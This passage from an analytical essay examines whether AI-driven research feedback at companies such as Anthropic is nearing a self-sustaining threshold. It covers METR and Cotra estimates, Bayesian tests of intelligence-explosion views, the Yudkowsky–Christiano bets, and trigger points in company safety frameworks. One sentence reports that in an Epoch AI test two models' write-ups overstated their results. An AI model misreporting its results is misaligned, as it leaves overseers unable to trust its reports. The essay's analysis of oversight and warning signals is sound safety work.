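Cotra stresses the first effect. AI's contribution must keep growing to sustain the faster pace, because the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes a four- to ninefold speed-up in researchers' work at the outset, and perhaps tenfold by now. That is far more than Kwa's 2.5 to 2.8, although Kwa counted only help with coding up to the second quarter of 2026. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from the latest internal models.

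If the fourfold and twelvefold reports were comparable, they would be direct evidence about the threshold. A threefold rise in research effort gives a gain of one if it happens over about seven ECI points, and a higher gain if it happens over fewer. But the reports describe labour, not total research effort. If effort rises with only the square root of labour, as in Cotra's simple model, a threefold rise in labour would have to happen within about three and a half points to give a gain of one.

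Nor does a single faster rate show whether progress is still speeding up, and Anthropic's outside inputs have not been fixed.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

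Whether that lowers the gain depends on which feedback loop the estimate covers. If a company buys chips because AI has made its researchers more productive, it is responding to better AI, so those chips belong in a model that includes computing power in the feedback. An estimate of whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips should exclude them, and by that standard Tadepalli's argument makes the threshold look further away.

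The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 can be explained without feedback. Anthropic may just have reached the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate showed no similar change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

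Epoch AI independently found support for the earlier jump, with strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Nobody attributed this acceleration to AI doing research, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough to do it. The acceleration shows that a new training method can double the pace of progress without any change in the feedback gain.

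METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. It disagrees about what has sustained the pace since then. Anthropic's scores should settle on a steeper straight line, as OpenAI's did, if nostalgebraist is right, and keep curving upwards if the feedback is strong and growing. A year of data, much of it from unreleased models, is too little to decide between the two explanations.

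### How much research AI can lead

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year.

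The rise is striking, but the share of work doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% of work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the total effect is probably larger. The figure is more useful for judging how quickly AI could take over the last human tasks, when the speedup may jump.

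A test that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 suggests that inventing training methods may be one of the tasks that remain. Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent such methods.

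The result is evidence that these models could not replace the people who devise new training methods. It is weaker evidence about the gain, because the gain also depends on many smaller improvements. Models already make some research decisions well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

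### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The writer and futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts the current gain at 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 implied by the fourfold survey figure. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 would mean that AI has made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025.

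Naam argues that impressive figures for AI's contribution translate into much smaller gains in actual progress, that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially growing resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion.

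Exponential growth in resources does not by itself show that the return to research is low. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the return is exactly one, and fully automated research would be at the threshold. The growth in resources does show that past progress relied heavily on outside inputs, but not whether AI could replace them.

Claims of diminishing returns, like claims of an explosion, can depend on the scale. By the calibration's figures, each further ECI point takes about 17% more computing power than the last, so a plot of the score against computing power flattens quickly and looks like sharply diminishing returns. The same data form a straight line when computing power is on a logarithmic scale. When the exponential of the score is plotted against computing power, both on linear scales, the curve rises ever more steeply.

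This is a good reason to distrust arguments from the shape of a curve, but it does not refute Naam's estimate. Cunningham and colleagues note that the choice of scale for capability does not affect the strength of the loop. If someone doubled every ECI score, a 1% rise in efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would raise research effort half as much, so the product would stay the same. The estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 is wrong only if Naam underestimates how much AI helps research or how much research responds to extra effort.

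Naam published this in September, before METR's assessment. A gain of 0.2 would raise the steady growth rate of efficiency by only a quarter, so it is too low if AI has caused most of a sustained doubling at Anthropic. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and says better data are needed.

### Data that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list what they would want from AI companies. The items that bear most directly on the gain are these:

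| Data from companies | What it would help to estimate | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on running AI for research, over time | How strongly research effort responds to better AI | No data |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain estimates |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth of human effort | Total headcount |
| Spending on experiments, by area and over time | How far experiments limit research | Rough estimates for a few companies |
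| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Whether better algorithms need larger training runs | A few studies of pretraining |

The first item, the share of research spending that goes on running AI, would probably help most for the least effort. A share of 5% would fit Naam's picture, while 50% and rising would be alarming. This measure would still be indirect, because companies may misjudge how useful AI is and spend too much or too little on it.

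A randomised trial of extra capability, which Cunningham and colleagues also want, would measure the missing response directly. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one. Because every team would have AI, fewer participants should refuse their assignment than in METR's trial, which such refusals spoiled. The models would need to be several ECI points apart to make the effect easier to measure. With a one-point gap, the company would have to distinguish a 9% improvement from a 15% one, but with a five-point gap the figures would be 50% and 100%.

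The trial would have to measure the results of finished research, such as how much computing power a team's improvements save, because counts of code or completed tasks would have the same problems as the surveys. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Companies could publish either result as a percentage without revealing how their methods work.

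## Whether threshold views can be tested in advance

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect AI progress to look ordinary until very late. Critics object that no evidence could count against this view. It gives no date for the explosion, so no number of quiet years can refute it, and its holders can also treat a sudden leap in AI's abilities as support. Only the explosion would settle the matter, which is too late for the answer to be useful.

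Christiano complained to Yudkowsky in their 2021 exchange that he didn't know what Yudkowsky's model ruled out, because it predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". Earlier that day Yudkowsky had written that he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

The complaint combines three claims that need separate answers:

- Nobody can test the view before an explosion.
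- Nobody can test it by watching trends in AI capability.
- The people who hold it have not said what would count against it.

Critical-threshold models predict a quiet period before rapid self-improvement begins, so observing a quiet period is a poor test of them. A better test is to measure the conditions that are supposed to lead to the threshold, just as inspecting a bridge's steel for cracks tests a forecast of collapse better than counting the cars that cross safely. Proponents who won't say which measurements would count against their forecast are at fault, but their vagueness doesn't make the threshold any less likely.

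### What quiet years can show

On the late-threshold view, the gain jumps above one with little warning. On the gradual view, it rises slowly enough for people to see progress speeding up before it passes one. On a third view, there is no explosion. Suppose all three start out equally likely, and the probability of five quiet years is 0.8 on the late-threshold view, 0.4 on the gradual view and 0.95 if there is no explosion. The first figure is below one because the explosion might come within the five years.

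Bayes' rule multiplies each view's old probability by the probability of what happened under that view, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. After five quiet years, the late-threshold view has a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.95), or about 37%. The table continues the calculation, assuming that the probability of a quiet period under each view stays the same for every further five years.

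| Quiet years | Late threshold | Gradual acceleration | No explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| 10 | 38% | 9% | 53% |
| 20 | 33% | 2% | 65% |

Quiet years count most against the gradual view and do little to distinguish a late threshold from no explosion at all. After 20 quiet years, the late-threshold view is as probable as it was at the start, and the odds in favour of no explosion over a late threshold have risen from 1:1 to 2:1. The critics are therefore nearly right that trends provide no evidence between these two views. Believers in a late threshold cannot claim the quiet as a success either, because their view gains a few percentage points at first only because the gradual view loses more.

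A threshold view is easier to test if its proponent names a date. If someone thought the explosion would probably come within five years, and so gave five quiet years a probability of only 0.3, then five quiet years would lower the probability of the late-threshold view to 18%. Yudkowsky declined to name a date in 2013, writing that neither he nor anyone else knew even the decade. That may have been honest, but it made his view much harder to test.

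Now suppose that AI progress visibly speeds up instead. If the probability of this was 0.6 on the gradual view and 0.05 on each of the others, the gradual view rises to 86% and the others fall to 7% each. (The late-threshold view's remaining 0.15 is the chance of an explosion with no visible acceleration first.)

But 0.05 is too low if other things can speed up progress, as reasoning models did in 2024. If the probability of visible acceleration is 0.7 under the gradual view and 0.35 under each of the other two, seeing it raises the gradual view only to 50% and leaves the others at 25% each. The strength of the evidence from an acceleration therefore depends on what caused it.

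### The search for a bet

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for events to which they would assign different probabilities. One candidate was the revenue of Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. Christiano guessed that it would start below $10 million a year and double every year. Yudkowsky said that he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years, and that he might bet on anything except Christiano's smooth curve.

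Christiano and Yudkowsky could have scored such a bet, but the result would have been little evidence about an explosion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. That revenue covers much more than coding, but if coding income followed a similar path, it grew much faster than Christiano guessed and more smoothly than Yudkowsky's examples suggest.

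Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what had already happened. In November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. He suggested that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. By one outside estimate, the program needed about a quarter as much data as its predecessor. Christiano thought a fourfold improvement in a year was unremarkable on a benchmark that few people worked on and that had already been improving quickly. He said his view would be seriously challenged by a big AI application that came from a clever insight in a field with little competition.

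Dated forecasts were more reliable than memory. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and he cited this as a failure. A reader checked the records and found that two forecasting sites had put the chance at about 65% just before the match.

The search did produce one well-known bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit", because his probability was twice Christiano's. Otherwise Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because 92% is only slightly more than 84%.

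Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano over whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Under the terms posted on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a credible public announcement was enough to settle the bet, and Christiano conceded.

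Taken at face value, the result means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much weight as Christiano's. Christiano had said beforehand that a smaller update would be reasonable because neither had thought very carefully about the question. In early 2022 the prediction market's probability was between 40% and 58%, so its traders did better than either man, without needing a theory of intelligence explosions.

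The wager was also a poor test of the threshold. Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That would change when he expected it to arrive, but not how suddenly. Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard a year before AI reached gold, which fits fairly well with his view that a slightly worse system would come first.

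Christiano and Yudkowsky found no clean disagreement that would be resolved in time and on which Yudkowsky would make a surprising prediction. This supports the complaint that he had not said what would count against his view, at least over the next few years.

### Tests in the economy

Yudkowsky did make a prediction over a longer period. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano expects that it will. Yudkowsky expects the one-year doubling to come first, provided that an AI transforming the solar system in a few days counts as one. If the four-year doubling came first, it would show that Yudkowsky was wrong, possibly while people could still use the information.

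However, the test can settle the question in advance only if Christiano's forecast is right. If no four-year doubling comes, the forecast fails only when output doubles in a single year, which may be the explosion itself. Christiano ran into the same difficulty when he offered a bet on growth. He gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before then unless the world was about to end.

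Economists have looked for signs that might come sooner. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined a singularity as the point where economic growth passes 20% a year. In his model, if computers and software replace labour easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above one), they take a growing share of income and growth keeps rising. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year, growth rises beyond the range of the paper's chart after about 70 years.

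Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to the United States. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them every month and adds other indicators.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
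| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital's share is rising | Positive, but over 100 years away | One strong, two mild |
| Official figures miss productivity growth | Negative | Dropped, hard to measure |

The distances in the second column come from extending past trends, a method that tends to fail when there is a threshold. For example, growth in the simulation passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, and the US share would reach that level around 2100 if it kept rising at its recent pace.

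In July 2026, two of Stanford's 12 indicators showed strong evidence of transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The Lab sees "no decisive evidence" so far. Its "mild" rating starts at the 80th percentile of the range expected from pre-2020 data, so two or three of 12 unrelated indicators should be rated at least "mild" by chance. Six were, but many of the indicators overlap. Both indicators rated "strong" are also shares that were already rising before 2020. The Lab deliberately compares current figures with a trend that it holds flat from 2010, so the continuation of an old trend counts as evidence.

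One of the dropped tests shows how uncertain the theory is. Nordhaus expected capital to rise relative to output as a singularity approached, so he took the absence of such a rise as evidence against one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the ratio would eventually fall, because each unit of capital would produce more. If economists cannot agree which direction would signal a singularity, the ratio is weak evidence either way.

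Experts also disagree about current productivity. The Lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, wrote of a "productivity revival" in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In July the Lab found no break in the growth of labour productivity.

Prices might give an earlier signal than output. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which should push interest rates up. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates as neutral in an earlier edition of its tracker and as mild evidence by July 2026. Todd watches the cost of renting AI chips, which had typically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months. But these prices partly reflect what investors expect, and investors may know no more about the threshold than anyone else.

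Nordhaus's tests provide little evidence about the gain in AI research because they concern machines replacing workers throughout the economy. As *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth accelerates in his simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. An AI company could pass the threshold in its own research while all 12 Stanford indicators stayed neutral, and Yudkowsky expects something like that.

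### Measuring the parts

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test of the feedback itself. It estimates

p = d log(dI/dt) / d log I

where I is AI capability. This is the percentage rise in the speed of improvement that goes with a 1% rise in capability, and it plays the same role as the exponent in Ord's equation. If the growth rate rises by 10% while capability doubles, p is about 1.14. The test looks for periods in which p is reliably above one.

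The test has a serious weakness when it relies on capability data alone. If outside effort grows steadily and the gain is constant and below one, efficiency eventually grows exponentially, so p is exactly one whether the gain is 0 or 0.9. Faster investment can also temporarily push p above one. The paper therefore adds tests for the contribution of resources and for physical limits such as memory and power, which is the right approach because these tests examine what causes the trend.

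A company can measure some parts of the gain while progress is still ordinary. Forethought's central gain of 1.2 for fully automated software research depends on a guess that 1% more labour gives 0.5% more research effort. If a company ran a trial and measured 0.2% instead, the gain would be 0.48, and automating the last human task would not bring software research to the threshold. If it measured 0.9%, the gain would be 2.16, and people who expect no explosion would have to explain what would prevent one.

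Such a result could shift the odds more than 20 quiet years would. Suppose that a high response has a probability of 0.8 on both explosive views and 0.2 if there will be no explosion. If it came after five quiet years, a high response would raise the probability of the late-threshold view from 37% to 56% and lower that of the no-explosion view from 44% to 17%. The odds between these two views would change fourfold, compared with twofold after 20 quiet years.

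Telling a late threshold from a gradual approach requires knowing how the gain changes as AI takes over more of the work. A company could test full automation on a small scale by giving AI a complete research programme on small models, with a fixed supply of chips and no human help, and measuring whether each generation found more improvement than the last. It could then repeat the programme with people doing a tenth of the work. If the gain were far below one with people involved and well above one without them, a late jump would be a serious possibility. But small models may not behave like large ones, and a test with very capable AI would carry some of the risk it was supposed to measure.

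In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a different way to make the debate testable. He wanted each side to write down curves relating investment in intelligence to results, and to state which historical observations ruled out which curves. He believed that history, especially human evolution, already ruled out most of the regular curves that do not lead to an intelligence explosion. He therefore thought his view could be tested, but mostly against past evidence, and critics can dispute how well that evidence applies to AI.

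He also gave an upper bound. If an intelligence explosion was possible at all, he expected one to be started by an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that explored computer science more deeply and widely than any earlier AI designers had. This prediction could prove wrong, because AI of that standard could exist for some time without progress accelerating. But the test would come very late, and in the same paper he said he did not expect strong data on the best warning sign of an imminent explosion.

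Measurement helps least if the jump depends on an insight that nobody has had yet, because every part of the gain could look harmless until then. Yudkowsky recognised a similar problem with arguments from "unknown unknowns", meaning abilities that a superintelligence might discover but people cannot foresee. He wrote that an argument that is impossible to defeat is insensitive to reality, and said that his case was supposed to work without relying on unknown unknowns. The same standard should apply to unknown insights. They justify leaving some probability on a sudden jump whatever the measurements are, but not a high probability.

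### What would count against each view

The observations below would be evidence against each view, though none would be conclusive alone.

| View | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Late threshold after a long silence | AI speeds up research several-fold over some years while the measured gain stays below one |
| | The gain rises in small, even steps as AI takes over more tasks |
| | Large numbers of AI systems as good as the best human researchers do not make progress accelerate |
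| Gradual acceleration | AI takes over most AI research with no earlier rise in the pace of progress |
| | A cheap project in a neglected field suddenly produces an extremely valuable system |
| | World output doubles in one year with no four-year doubling before it |
| No explosion | Progress keeps accelerating while computing power and human labour stay fixed |
| | Trials put the gain of fully automated research well above one |
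| | Small research programmes run entirely by AI find more improvement in each generation |

Most of these observations could come before an intelligence explosion, so threshold views can be tested in advance. Several require data that only AI companies can collect.

The no-explosion view needs the same scrutiny as the others because it is also consistent with every quiet year. In an introduction to Naam's essay, the blogger Noah Smith wrote that people would have to wait and see whether the singularity arrives. Naam's own view is easier to test because he estimates how far the feedback is from sustaining itself, and a good measurement could show that estimate to be wrong.

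### The acceleration of 2026

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, the company's own capability index put it about six months ahead after only two months. Todd considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large training run, which it could not keep repeating.
- AI had learned general skills that would keep speeding up its progress on long tasks.
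- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd thought the most likely explanations for the faster pace were a fluke, catching up or a large training run. After a fluke or a single large run, progress should return to its old pace, whereas the spread of general skills should keep the faster pace going. Todd listed things to watch over the following three months, including the next one or two major models, revenue and better estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Someone who believes in a late threshold could make a similar list.

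METR later tentatively concluded that AI had caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. This makes a fluke or one large run a less likely explanation, although Anthropic may still have been catching up with OpenAI.

If METR is right about the cause, feedback has become visible at a leading company, probably before the gain has reached one. That is evidence against the version of the late-threshold view in which AI research itself stays quiet until the end. In the Bayesian example, such an acceleration lowers the probability of the late-threshold view from 33% to between 7% and 25%, depending on how often other causes speed up progress. The acceleration also fits Christiano's expectation that progress would be about twice as fast by the time AI did most of the research. If anything, the doubling came early, since Anthropic estimated that Claude led only about a quarter of the company's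 research and development in August.

Yudkowsky could reply that he never predicted a quiet period inside AI companies. He said in 2021 that people would always be able to find earlier systems that seemed to foreshadow the last one, and his firmest forecast was about world output, which is still growing at around its usual rate. That defence is fair, but it makes the view much less alarming, because people who watch AI research can still get a warning if the quiet period is only in the economy.

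The acceleration is much weaker evidence against a sudden jump at the end. Automating the last few tasks could still raise the gain from 0.6 to 1.2 in a few months, even after research had visibly sped up for years. Someone who expects such a jump can no longer cite ordinary progress as a prediction of the theory, and should say how large a jump to expect and which remaining human tasks are holding it back.

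## Choosing trigger points when the warning may come late

A warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. That time runs from the first reliable signal of AI-driven acceleration to the point where progress becomes too fast to manage. A trigger point is an observation that people agree in advance will set off a response. It has to come early enough that the response, once decided on, can take effect before progress reaches that speed.

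### How much time a signal leaves

Suppose a company notices when AI has doubled the pace of its progress. This speed-up then doubles every three months, and nobody can manage the consequences once progress is 16 times as fast as before, when a year's progress takes about three weeks. Going from 2 to 16 takes three doublings, or nine months. If outsiders learn about the signal a quarter late, they have six. In general:

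lead time = doubling time × log₂(unmanageable speed-up / speed-up at the signal) − reporting delay

These figures are invented, but at least one real proposal would take longer to put into effect. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, three times the six months in the example, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article the news site Transformer published in December 2026. Congress would also have to pass the bill first.

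Noticing the acceleration sooner would help only a little. Moving the signal from a speed-up of 2 to 1.25 would add two months, and so would cutting the reporting delay from three months to one. With a three-month delay, an 18-month response would finish in time only if the speed-up took at least seven months to double. The doublings could also get faster, and if each took half as long as the one before, the nine months would shrink to a little over five.

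The time left depends heavily on the gain. The table shows how long the pace takes to go from 2 to 16 times its starting rate at a constant gain. It uses Jones's equation with the earlier values (0.6 for both λ and β, and outside effort growing at 0.7 a year).

| Gain k | Months from 2 times to 16 times | Months left after a quarter's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 56 |
| 1.2 | 28 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 13 |
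| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The nine-month example, with a gain a little over 2, is therefore pessimistic. An 18-month response would be in time at a gain of 1.2 but not at 1.5, and someone who knew only that the pace had doubled could not tell which gain applied. If the gain kept rising, there would be less time than the table shows.

### What a trigger can measure

The most obvious trigger is an outcome, such as how fast benchmark scores rise from one model to the next, but outcomes tend to come late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind those models is over. It also takes several models to distinguish a new trend from a single jump, and outsiders usually see only the models that companies release. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities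 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Triggers based on outcomes can also cause false alarms. A trigger set at a doubling of the pace of progress would probably have gone off at OpenAI in 2024 because of reasoning models.

Tracking inputs to research should give earlier notice. A company could track the share of its research that AI leads, how much it spends on running AI for research, or how much faster AI makes its researchers. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of research takes at least a fourfold speed-up in researchers' work, so a trigger set at a threefold speed-up would be reached before the pace doubles. But the speed-up might stall at threefold, and staff are poor judges of it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company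 had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR still wanted more such evidence, and recommended that Anthropic report other leading indicators.

An input trigger set at full automation would come too late, because research could already be many times faster by then. METR made a related criticism in its February review, that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

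A good estimate of the gain would be the best trigger, since the gain largely determines how much time is left. But the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives values from 0.28 to 1.13, depending on the assumed productivity of Anthropic's staff, so nobody knows whether a trigger set at 0.5, or even at 1, would already have been reached. Even an accurate estimate could come too late if automating the last few tasks made the gain jump.

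Using all three seems best, with less burdensome responses tied to early, unreliable signals and more burdensome ones tied to stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible, but version 3.4 does not add any for AI research.

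### The thresholds companies have set

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for AI-driven research. The OpenAI entries below come from its *Preparedness Framework* and the Google DeepMind entries from its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company and version | What AI can do | How fast AI progresses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and likely to accelerate further |
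| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. "Critical": work as a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than in the past because of AI |

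Companies revise these thresholds often, so the 2025 wording may be out of date. Anthropic alone changed its threshold in February, April and July 2026.

OpenAI's 2025 framework describes the superhuman researcher as a leading indicator and the fivefold pace as a lagging one. The lag could be serious because, in the nine-month example, progress becomes five times as fast about four months after it has doubled. If OpenAI then waited three months to be sure that the pace would last, two months would remain. OpenAI committed to a correspondingly drastic response, which is to halt further development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for the pace of progress has no number, which makes it harder to apply but also less likely to exclude a case on a technicality.

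### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic measures progress by multiplying growth in computing power by growth in algorithmic efficiency. In the policy's example, each triples in a year, so progress is ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase. Anthropic compares the actual rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

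Progress can double in this sense while the gain is still well below one. The definition also requires that progress seem likely to accelerate further, which brings it closer to the threshold in the models. Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that it wanted to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that this had proven difficult to put into practice.

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Its reason was that such a trend might continue. That is a sensible short-term forecast, but the rule excludes a case that the models allow. In Burtsev's scenario with a starting gain of 0.75, the gain passes one and feedback nearly halves the time to artificial general intelligence, but the pace of progress never doubles.

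A difficult case for the new definition soon arose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

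Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and concluded that its models did not meet the threshold. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to a news summary on Webull. Earlier in the year, Anthropic (2026) had admitted that ruling out its previous threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

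METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. It agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's broader findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by November.

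Five days after the review, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

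Almost four months passed between 15 July and the announcement, which is nearly half of the nine months in the example. METR had unusually good access for most of that time, and the ordinary schedule could be slower. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the information in it can be up to 30 days old. A change just after one report's cut-off date could therefore go unreported for about seven months, and outside reviewers would then have another 30 days to comment. The policy requires an analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks, but this helps only if the company notices the increase in risk. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

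Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop developing AI. Its planned responses include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems check for threats, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic will not commit to following them alone. It does commit to delaying development where necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if all competitors close to having one have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match.

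On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing release may protect the public from a dangerous product, but it does little to slow the feedback loop if the company keeps using unreleased models for research. In August, Anthropic had also planned to keep a powerful internal model unreleased without slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

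In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicted that if a laboratory technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, it would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. Anthropic's announcement counts somewhat against that prediction, although Zinner found no mention of the announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. It is too early to tell how much the company will change as a result.

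### The cost of false alarms

It is more useful to ask how probable the danger must be to justify a particular response than to ask whether the speed-up has reached exactly 2. No available measurement can distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2, and the difference hardly matters for safety.

Suppose a response costs C and would avoid a loss of L if AI research really is approaching a dangerous threshold. If the probability of that is p, the expected benefit of responding is p × L. Responding is worthwhile when this exceeds the cost, or:

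p > C/L

The table applies the rule to three responses, with invented figures and a possible loss of $1 trillion.

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided if the danger is real | Respond if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports of internal data | $50 million | $10 billion | 0.5% |
| Outside evaluators and better security | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2% |
| Six-month halt to the largest training runs | $100 billion | $500 billion | 20% |

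A single trigger for all three would be wasteful. With a 20% trigger, companies would delay easy precautions far too long, and with a 0.5% trigger, they would repeatedly halt research for little reason.

Raising alarms can be worthwhile even if most of them are false. If each alarm has a 2% chance of being real, 49 out of 50 would be false on average. Responding to all 50 with evaluators and better security would cost $100 billion, the same as the loss avoided in the one real case. False alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings, and C should account for that.

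This rule uses the probability of danger, which can be much lower than the probability that a company has crossed its own threshold. METR's review, for example, found a crossing plausible but the catastrophic risk low.

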